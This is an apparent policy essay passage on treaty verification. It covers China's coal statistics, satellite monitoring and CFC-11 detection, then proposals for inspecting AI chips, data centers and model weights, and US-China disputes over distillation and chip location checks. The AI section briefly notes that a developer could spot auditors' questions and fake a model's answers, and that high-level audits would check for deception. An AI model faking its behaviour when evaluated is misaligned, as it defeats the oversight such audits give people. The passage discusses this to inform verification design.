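5. The team sends the government a draft, considers its comments and publishes a report. It makes recommendations on mandatory requirements and offers "encouragements" on the rest.
6. Other governments can ask the country questions, first in writing and then at an open session.

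The experts cannot judge whether a country's target or its policies are adequate, or whether a developing country needs the flexibility it claims. They have no right to enter a power station or test its coal. If a government fails to report, a committee can take up the matter, but it cannot impose penalties.

Experts conducting a review like this are good at finding mistakes, such as an omitted gas, an outdated emission factor or a coal total lower than the country's own trade statistics imply. They would probably miss a false coal total if the government had made all its tables agree with it. Chemical weapons inspectors face a similar problem with a plant's records, but they can also inspect the plant itself.

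### China's coal figures

The weakness of China's statistics became clear soon after Cancún. In 2012 Dabo Guan and colleagues calculated China's carbon dioxide emissions for 2010 from two sets of official energy data, one national and one provincial. The provincial figures added up to 1.4 billion tons more than the national figure, a gap about as large as Japan's annual emissions. Differences in reported coal use caused most of the gap.

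China's own statisticians later raised their estimate of the country's coal consumption in 2012 from about 3.5 billion tons to about 4.1 billion, an increase of 17 percent. An economic census had found coal use that earlier surveys had missed, much of it in small companies and factories. The new figures attracted worldwide attention in November 2015, a few weeks before the Paris conference.

Emissions did not necessarily rise by the same percentage. In 2015 Zhu Liu and colleagues published measurements of coal from thousands of Chinese mines and found that it contained much less carbon than the standard international emission factor implied. They concluded that China had used about 10 percent more energy between 2000 and 2012 than its national statistics recorded, but that its 2013 emissions were 14 percent lower than other prominent estimates. The understated coal total and the overstated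 emission factor had partly offset each other.

These errors mattered for the target that China had announced before Copenhagen. The government later said that by 2020 it had cut emissions per unit of output by 48.4 percent from 2005, more than it had promised. If statisticians had undercounted emissions by the same proportion in both years, the percentage would not change. But if the figure for 2005 was right and the true figure for 2020 was 10 percent higher, the cut would be

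1 − (0.516 × 1.10) = 43 percent

China would still have met its target. If the true figure for 2020 was 17 percent higher, the cut would be just under 40 percent, and China would have narrowly missed the target. A correction as large as the one for coal in 2012 could therefore have changed the result, though there is no sign that the 2020 figures were that far wrong.

Guan's team used published Chinese data, and the correction came from a Chinese census. International reviewers did not find the missing coal, and China had not yet filed its first report under the Cancún rules. The published revision counts partly in China's favor, because a government determined to hide its emissions would not have released it. But for years other countries had been negotiating with figures that left out hundreds of millions of tons of coal.

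Domestic accounting has also suffered from deliberate fraud. In 2021 China opened a national carbon market that requires power companies to hold permits for their emissions. A company without proper laboratory tests of its coal had to use a high default emission factor, so it could save money by faking the tests. In March 2022 the environment ministry publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of falsifying data or doing careless work. China's own inspectors had caught them, as its negotiators at Copenhagen had said they would, but outsiders could not tell how many other cases the inspectors had missed.

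### Whether the softer system worked

China's reporting has improved slowly since 2009. The Cancún rules called for a report every two years from the end of 2014. China filed three, in 2017, 2019 and 2023, and their newest emissions figures were for 2012, 2014 and 2018 respectively. Its first report under the Paris rules, dated December 2024, covered 2020 and 2021. The delay between the emissions and the report had fallen from a decade to about three years, while rich countries were reporting within two. The next reports are due at the end of December 2026.

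This is a fair result for a system that cannot compel anyone. China now compiles detailed inventories and answers questions from foreign experts, which it was unwilling to promise when it arrived in Copenhagen. Repeated reviews also give its statisticians a reason to fix errors before others point them out. But China's own needs may explain as much of the improvement, since it could not run a carbon market without better data.

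China's latest target will be harder for the system to check. In September 2025 President Xi Jinping announced that by 2035 China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak. An error of a few percent in either the peak or the 2035 figure could change whether China appears to have met the target. Earlier targets allowed for much larger errors because they required much larger percentage changes.

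### What satellites can check

Obama's remark about satellites was premature in 2009. NASA had lost its first satellite for measuring carbon dioxide in a failed launch that February, and a Japanese one launched a month earlier could not measure a country's emissions. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos in the 1970s, but a silo is much easier to detect than extra carbon dioxide in air that already contains it. Even a large power station raises the amount of carbon dioxide in the column of air above it by only about 1 percent.

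NASA launched a replacement in 2014. Ray Nassar and colleagues showed in 2017 that it could estimate the emissions of single power stations. For several American plants, their estimates were within 1 to 17 percent of the daily figures the operators reported. But the satellite measures a strip only about ten kilometers wide and cannot measure through clouds, so it rarely collects good data on any one plant. It could help expose a large power station that reported half its real emissions, but could not confirm a national cut of 7 percent, particularly since forests and crops also absorb and release carbon dioxide. Europe plans to launch satellites that will cover much wider areas.

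Methane is easier to check because there is much less of it in the air, so a leak stands out. In 2019 Scot Miller and colleagues used Japanese satellite data to show that China's methane emissions had kept rising by about 1.1 million tons a year from 2010 to 2015. In 2010 China had introduced rules requiring coal mines to capture or burn more of their methane, and the data suggested the rules were not working. Newer satellites can trace large leaks to individual mines and gas wells.

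Ground instruments outside China have detected a more definite violation. The Montreal Protocol has banned production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and warms the planet, worldwide since 2010. Emissions began rising again a few years later. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China investigated and closed illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The measurements required no permission to enter China. CFC-11 was easier to police than carbon dioxide because almost any new production was illegal, whereas the presence of carbon dioxide does not by itself prove a violation.

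### The United States in 2026

The United States has since withdrawn from much of the system it demanded at Copenhagen. It left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, a year after President Trump's administration gave notice. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention, the source of the older duty to file a yearly inventory. That withdrawal takes effect one year after formal notice, so the United States remains a party until at least January 2027.

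The United States had already stopped meeting some of its obligations. The Biden administration filed a first report under the Paris rules in December 2024, but the Trump administration did not submit the annual inventory due in April 2025. Government staff had prepared one, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, obtained it through a freedom of information request and published it. In September 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to end emissions reporting for most of the roughly 8,000 facilities and suppliers in its national program. A reviewer would use their reports, among other plant data, to check an American inventory.

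China's coal revision showed that the United States had good reason for its demand in 2009. But the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement supports a complaint that developing countries made at the time, that Washington wanted other governments to answer for promises it might not keep itself. China remains in the agreement, and experts from other countries can question its figures there. American experts can still estimate China's emissions from satellite data and published statistics, but their government has given up its right to question China under Article 13.

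## 2023 to 2026: what an AI inspector would need to see

No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors access to AI data centers or to the companies that build AI models. Since 2023, when governments began to pay close attention to advanced AI, researchers have published detailed proposals for how such inspections could work. How much a host country would have to show inspectors depends mostly on what it had promised.

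Developers need data, algorithms that turn the data into a model, and computing power from thousands of specialized chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider the chips easiest to control because they are physical objects. Nobody can easily prove that they have not copied a dataset. Most proposals therefore begin with chips.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

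The simplest claim to check is that a data center holds the chips its owner has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that needs no new technology. Each government would register the location of its AI chips. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample and install cameras to make sure no chips left the building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that inspectors could compare each chip's identification number with the register and look for signs of tampering. Inspectors would have to walk through the building but would not need to know what the chips were computing.

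Proving that no training run exceeds a limit takes much more access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.

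A data center's operator would keep a record of what its chips had done to show that it had stayed under the limit. Inspectors would test the record, for example by repeating part of the recorded work, which requires the training code, settings and data. They would also work out whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a banned training run. Power use alone would probably not show whether chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart think power readings would reveal more if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn which power pattern matched each kind of work.

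The lower the limit on the size of a run, the more complete the record has to be, and the more intrusive the inspections. Suppose, with rounded numbers, that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A run of 10²⁴ calculations then takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on 1,000 chips. A data center with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the other 1 percent would still be enough for 12 runs of that size. With a limit of 10²⁶, the same 1 percent would cover only about an eighth of one run at the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be, and because better algorithms keep making small runs more productive.

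An agreement might also require developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model in use was the one tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that questioning the public version would not be enough. A dishonest developer might recognize the inspectors' questions and fake the answers, and inspectors would learn nothing about models used in secret. They would need some way to compare the weights and code from the test with those running in the data center.

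*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit for AI companies. The lowest takes a few weeks and relies mainly on questioning several versions of a model. The next takes months and adds staff interviews, extensive internal documents and partial access to the model's inner workings. At the highest level, which would give "treaty-grade" confirmation, auditors would check continuously for deception and need to fully understand the company's systems, hardware and management.

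The hardest claim to prove is that nobody is doing banned research. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms because a better algorithm could make a model more capable without exceeding the limit on calculations. But a small team might do such work with few chips. Harack and colleagues observe that a government can show inspectors what one team is doing but can hardly show that no other team exists. Inspectors would have to read documents and code, interview staff and hope for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner than most technical methods, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. Wasil and colleagues note that a developer could also move the work to an organization that had never registered as an AI developer. In 1987, Michael Krepon raised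 the same objection to searches for hidden missiles.

### What each kind of access exposes

The harm from a leak depends on what inspectors handle and on who else uses the data center:

| Access | What it helps to prove | What it can expose | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits, floor plans and network maps | The declared chips are there | Entrances, cooling, power supply and network connections | Helps a saboteur or hacker; worst at military sites |
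| Power and network records | The chips' workload matches the declaration | The size and timing of projects | Usually modest |
| Activity logs | The chips did only permitted work | Customers' questions and documents | Serious, especially if governments are customers |
| Training code and settings | The developer trained the model as declared | Methods that rivals can reuse | Severe and hard to reverse |
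| Model weights | The model in use is the one the developer tested | The whole product | The most severe commercial loss |
| Staff interviews and research documents | No banned research is under way | Plans and unpublished results | Unpredictable, from trivial to grave |

Anyone with enough chips could run a model as soon as they had copied its weights, whereas a competitor who steals a chemical recipe still has to build a plant. An inspector cannot memorize the weights, because a large model can have a trillion of them. At two bytes each, they would fill two terabytes, about the capacity of a portable hard drive. The risk of theft therefore comes from the inspector's equipment, and a host could reduce it by supplying or searching that equipment, as the Soviet Union and the United States did with cameras and measuring instruments.

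Code is easier to steal by looking, because an experienced engineer could remember a useful method after one reading and apply it at another company, where nobody could easily prove where it came from. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, sees this as a general weakness of human inspectors, who notice and remember things unrelated to their task. He prefers computer programs that check private data and report only the result. The success of the engineer in the trial at Monsanto's Louisiana plant supports Harack's concern.

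Harack and colleagues expect that a military will not want a rival to know where all its AI chips are if it considers them crucial. The owner of a commercial data center has less reason to object to disclosing its location, since the address is often already public. Governments could reduce the problem by keeping AI chips away from other sensitive facilities.

Unpublished results can be a matter of national security. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

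An inspector checking that a developer had tested its models properly would ask for records of this kind. A foreign inspector who read them could have learned of the weaknesses before anyone had fixed the affected systems. Even a log without results might have revealed the dates. The US government would probably have objected to such an inspection as strongly as the companies would.

The need for secrecy in this case should fade. The companies expect to move their systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027, and they acknowledge that other laboratories could make similar discoveries. In the meantime, an inspection agreement would need a rule for keeping such results from inspectors. A developer hiding banned research could use that rule by claiming to have found something equally dangerous, and inspectors would have trouble checking the claim without seeing the secret.

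### Why AI is a hard case

Coe and Vaynman's model explains why exposure can prevent an agreement, but not which technologies carry the greatest risk of exposure. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe try to identify them using two variables. The first is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors need to look more closely when the two are hard to distinguish. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is used throughout both, a close inspection reveals much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

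They applied these variables to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, some of which changed category over time:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from about 1970 | Inspection exposes too much, but states can often do without it: warships |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | States need close inspection but can tolerate it: nuclear material | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, satellites from about 1970 |

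The nuclear case shows why the second variable matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they did not fear for the rest of the country's defenses. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

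In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s this was harder, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses had also come to depend on satellites. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a good way for the Soviets to verify that, and the talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

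Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same dead zone. Signs that a system is for military use may exist only in its code, and the same methods will serve many weapons and commercial products. They therefore expect that efforts to limit military AI will fail, and suggest that governments might do better to agree on how they use AI than on what they build. But other governments could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage.

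Their evidence for the dead zone is fairly strong. Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology has been the subject of an arms control agreement, and the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors. But five cases is a small sample, and it does not include AI. Their list also leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, partly because states gain less from limiting them. Much military AI does only that, so the past failures may not predict how governments would treat a technology they feared in its own right.

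The dead zone also depends on what an agreement bans. If it banned only military AI, inspectors would have to establish each model's purpose. If it banned every training run above a certain size, purpose would not matter, just as it did not for CFC-11. That would ease the first problem, but it would also restrict civilian AI. It would not ease the second, because inspectors would still be working in data centers that hold other people's secrets.

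### Whether outsiders can see enough

Some of these secrets would be safer if governments could check an agreement from outside. The largest data centers are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so governments could also try to track new chips from the factory. Wasil and colleagues also list customs records, payments and tips from insiders as possible evidence.

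These methods would work best for an agreement that limited the number or size of very large data centers. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders might detect secret sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but they would not rely on detecting smaller ones. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and probably only a small fraction contain AI chips. An owner could hide a site by putting it underground or pumping its heat into a lake. Developers may also learn to train one model across many smaller sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring wherever someone kept more than 16 high-end chips together (about $500,000 worth in 2025), and no satellite could find a group that small.

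Satellite images also cannot show what chips are doing. Baker and colleagues write that there is "a large leap" from locating a data center to determining its use. After SALT I limited only launchers, both superpowers put more warheads on their missiles. A limit on data centers alone would similarly give developers a reason to get more from each chip through better algorithms, which outsiders cannot photograph.

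The visibility of large data centers therefore weakens the case for pessimism but does not refute it. It could help verify a limit on large sites while exposing few secrets, and it would help inspectors decide where to look. It would not show that a developer had tested the right model or avoided banned research, and it would do very little to verify a low limit on training.

### Inspection in 33 earlier treaties

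If governments admitted inspectors, they would have to decide who should employ them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws for guidance on a database at Uppsala University of 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

- In treaties between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. An international organization supplied the inspectors in only 4.9 percent, compared with 47.4 percent in treaties with more parties.
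- All ten promises not to interfere with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties.
- International organizations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspection organization to continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, and to send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The need to make such accusations is the main reason governments have not used challenge inspections of chemical plants. But false alarms would open innocent companies to inspection, and continuous monitoring would give analysts more data to study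 than a short visit would.

The numbers cover only the arrangements states accepted, so they cannot show which one would overcome resistance. The pattern also reverses for two-party treaties, in which each side has nearly always sent its own inspectors to the other. An AI treaty of this kind between the United States and China would put American engineers in Chinese data centers and Chinese engineers in American ones.

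Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify three ways in which AI differs from what earlier treaties covered. The first is that peaceful and harmful uses are more closely mixed in AI. They contrast sarin, a nerve gas with no civilian use, with chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. This overstates the difference, because chemical inspectors also check substances with civilian uses, such as thiodiglycol. But those inspectors can usually test for a known substance, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether a model's ability was dangerous.

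International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would therefore struggle to keep its best people, and those who left would probably join the companies most interested in what they had seen. Chemical firms had a similar worry about inspectors who were thinking about their next job, but the pay gap makes it more serious for AI.

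The last difference is how quickly inspection rules would go out of date. The chemical treaty's rules have largely held since 1997, but AI abilities change substantially every six to 24 months, and inspectors would need new procedures just as often. A chemical company can agree once on which rooms and records to show and rely on that agreement for years, whereas an AI company would have to renegotiate what to expose with almost every new generation of models.

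## 2023 to 2026: how governments object to AI inspection

Neither the United States nor China has formally asked to inspect the other's AI, so neither has refused an inspection. Their officials have objected in general terms to international control of AI, and the two countries have argued over copied models, exported chips and rented computing power. Those disputes are the best direct evidence of how each government would respond to a request for inspection. Predictions about whether they would agree depend mostly on comparisons with other technologies.

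### American objections and the distillation accusation

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later, after the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, he wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). President Trump took the same position in Shenzhen in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

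These objections concern who would control inspections, not what inspectors would see. They would rule out a large international inspectorate of the kind Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend, but not obviously a treaty under which American and Chinese officials inspected each other's sites, as American and Soviet officials did under the INF Treaty. Trump does not oppose verification as such, since he offered in 2025 to lead an effort to verify the ban on biological weapons. But no senior American official has publicly proposed admitting Chinese inspectors to American data centers, and a dispute over copying suggests why.

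On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers, without needing to see the strong model's weights or training code. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as standard practice in talks that July.

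Reuters reported in November that, according to an unnamed American official, Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies gained a great deal from answers that any customer could buy. American officials would then expect a Chinese inspector who read activity logs or training code to learn much more.

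The accusation also gives the United States a reason to want inspectors in China. If Chinese companies promised to stop distilling American models, American companies could search their own records for customers who asked suspiciously many questions, but a determined copier could spread the questions over thousands of accounts or buy the answers from a middleman. To confirm that a Chinese company had kept its promise, someone would have to examine its training data, which it would guard closely. American officials were in a similar position in the summer of 1987, when they wanted to search Soviet sites but did not want Soviet inspectors searching American ones.

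### Chinese sovereignty and secrecy

China's official position is more favorable to international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and that always stays under human control, but does not specify who should review it. It also asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty and obey local laws when they supply AI products abroad, and it opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' development. In July 2025, China proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. A government can support all of this and still insist on checking its own companies, as China did at Copenhagen.

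Any Chinese company that opened its records to foreigners would have to consider several laws:

- The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval.
- The same law restricts the export of "important data", a category that officials define sector by sector.
- The Counter-Espionage Law, which China broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", not just state secrets.
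- The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, also protects some government information below the level of a state secret.

The laws' definitions are so broad that an engineer answering a foreign inspector's question could not be sure the answer was legal. But these laws bind companies more than they bind the government. Chinese officials can approve a disclosure, and if China ratified a treaty, they would presumably grant whatever approvals it needed. If China cited its secrecy laws in a negotiation, that would therefore show that the government had not decided to allow inspection, rather than that it could not.

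A dispute over company accounts supports this reading. For more than a decade, China kept out inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that checks auditors' work, arguing that audit files on Chinese companies might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove such companies from American stock exchanges if the inspectors were kept out for three years. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022. The board then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, where they read complete audit files and interviewed the auditors. They could view but not copy some sensitive items, such as personal data.

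China had secrecy laws throughout, but it changed its practice when about 200 companies stood to lose access to American investors. It also gave up less than the agreement suggests, because five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced two weeks before the signing that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave reasons other than inspection, but their departure reduced what inspectors could see in later years.

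China has also let American officials check how its companies use American technology. Under a 2004 understanding, US Commerce Department officials visit Chinese buyers of controlled goods with staff from China's commerce ministry. China often delayed these visits. In October 2022 the department announced that if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, the department would put the buyer on a list that makes American goods harder to obtain, and after another 60 days it could move the buyer to a stricter list. By December it had completed enough checks to take about 25 Chinese companies off the first list. These visits establish where a machine is and roughly what it does, so they reveal much less than an inspection of an AI developer would.

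Some prominent Chinese scientists want technical methods for verifying claims about AI. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers in a statement calling for research on methods that would let states check safety claims by developers and perhaps by other states. Chinese and American researchers later wrote a joint paper on such methods. The statement and the paper don't commit the Chinese government, but Yao and Zhang are well connected in Beijing, and the government would probably have discouraged them if it considered the whole subject hostile.

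### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two leaders discussed AI at three meetings between May and November 2026.

| Meeting | What officials announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two governments would hold a dialogue on AI | What it would cover |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
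| Shenzhen, November | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | How this would work in practice |

The Chinese foreign ministry announced the first of these results, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House announced the second in a fact sheet, which also recorded that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The incident channel amounts to self-reporting, so a government could hide an accident by not reporting it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what notifications each side would give the other.

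The main evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is a statement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The day after the meeting, he said on television that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. According to Voice of America, none of the written statements issued after the talks included that agreement. China's account mentioned only the broader principle that AI should always be under human control. The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but neither government published a list of them.

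Neither government has announced any way to verify these promises. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise had a firmer written basis than the later ones, because both governments included it in their published summaries, but they provided no way to verify it either.

A promise about human involvement would also be unusually hard to verify. An inspector might find a step in a weapon's software at which an officer has to approve a strike, but an update could remove that step the day after the inspector left. Even if the step remained, an officer who approved hundreds of targets an hour might not really be deciding anything. To learn much, the inspector would have to see how the military planned to fight, and no military would willingly show that to its main rival. The agreement may therefore have been possible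 only because it was vague.

### Location checks on AI chips

The closest thing to an actual dispute over AI verification concerns chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping chips through other countries. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

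The simplest version measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the chip can be no farther away than

distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time / 2

If a chip's reply to the server takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of it. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore always takes at least 40 milliseconds to answer a server there, it is probably somewhere else. The check reveals the chip's approximate location but not what it is computing, so it exposes far less than a visit would.

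Chinese officials objected more to other functions that might come with location checks, such as remote shutdown, than to what the checks would reveal. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told the company to explain the security risks and submit evidence.

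Nvidia replied that its chips had no hidden access that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer opposing any requirement to build in secret access or a remote off switch. He compared such proposals to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The device included access for government agencies, and researchers found flaws in it. Reber thought such features would help hackers.

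Reber's reply did not settle whether the chips were safe, because a company can hardly prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. China was asking for verification, but its engineers would need the chips' designs and internal software to check for themselves, and Nvidia would treat both as trade secrets.

The suspicion had some basis. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The devices were in the packaging and the servers, not in Nvidia's chips, but they showed that the United States was willing to track the equipment without telling the buyer. With different software, a chip that could report its location might also be able to disable itself.

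Chinese officials also had a commercial motive. They want Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare about Nvidia helps. By November 2026, according to Bessent, China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy with an American license, while it tried to develop its own. Fear of hidden access would explain the low orders, but so would industrial policy. Nobody has publicly offered a location check that Chinese engineers could inspect in full. If Nvidia did and Beijing still objected, industrial policy would be the better explanation.

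American companies have resisted the mandate too. In March 2026, when a House committee approved a version of the act, the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but in December 2025 it had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could show which country they were in.

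As Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the committee's version allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the chips' approved destination as an alternative to electronic tracking, and the Commerce Department would choose among the methods. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrived. The criticism is fair, but advance notice would be less help to a company that had already passed its chips on, because an auditor who compared serial numbers with the sales records would find the chips missing.

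On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The House text, released five days later, would add requirements for businesses to track their chips and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The House could vote within days.

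If the bill becomes law, American rules will require checks on AI hardware in other countries but give foreign governments no comparable checks in the United States. The checks would also help enforce an export ban that China regards as hostile, which would make the same technology harder to use in a treaty. A location check designed by both governments could confirm that each kept its chips at declared sites, but Chinese officials would first have to accept a tool they knew as a way to deny them chips.

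### Data centers run by foreign firms

American and Chinese companies also run data centers in other countries, and a developer that wanted to avoid inspection at home could rent computing power there. On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to such rentals. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office, said the aim was to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through third countries, using what it called "remote computing arrangements" (BIS 2026).

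Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million points on the government's scale of chip performance. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at its 2022 release, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Chips at several sites can be counted together if the sites are linked and work as one. To comply, an operator has to know which of its customers have Chinese parent companies and how much computing power each customer uses. An inspector checking a limit on training runs would want much the same information, and the operator's customers would be just as reluctant to have it shared.

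The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempts many deliveries to companies with American headquarters. Suppose that a Chinese company runs a data center in Malaysia with American chips and rents it to a developer in a third country. Several parties would have some say over an inspection:

| Party | What it controls |
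|---|---|
| Malaysia's government | Whether foreign officials can enter the country and work there |
| The Chinese operator | The building, the network and the activity logs |
| The developer renting the chips | Its code, data and model weights, which it may have encrypted |
| China's government | Whether Chinese law lets the operator hand over records |
| The US government | Licenses for new chips and repairs |

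Only Malaysia could consent to a visit by foreign officials, who may not carry out inspections in another country without its permission. A private auditor would need only the operator's agreement. But Malaysia's consent would not give inspectors access to the developer's data, and the operator might have to disobey either a Malaysian order or a Chinese prohibition. The United States could not consent on anyone's behalf, but it could make access a condition of future chip supplies.

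The INF Treaty dealt with a simpler form of this problem. The United States kept its missiles in five Western European countries, which Soviet inspectors needed to visit. Three days after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, the five governments consented to the inspections in a separate agreement with the United States. East Germany and Czechoslovakia made similar arrangements with the Soviet Union. Those hosts were allies that wanted the treaty, and the missiles belonged to a government that had signed it. By contrast, a country that hosts data centers for both American and Chinese companies could lose customers from either country.

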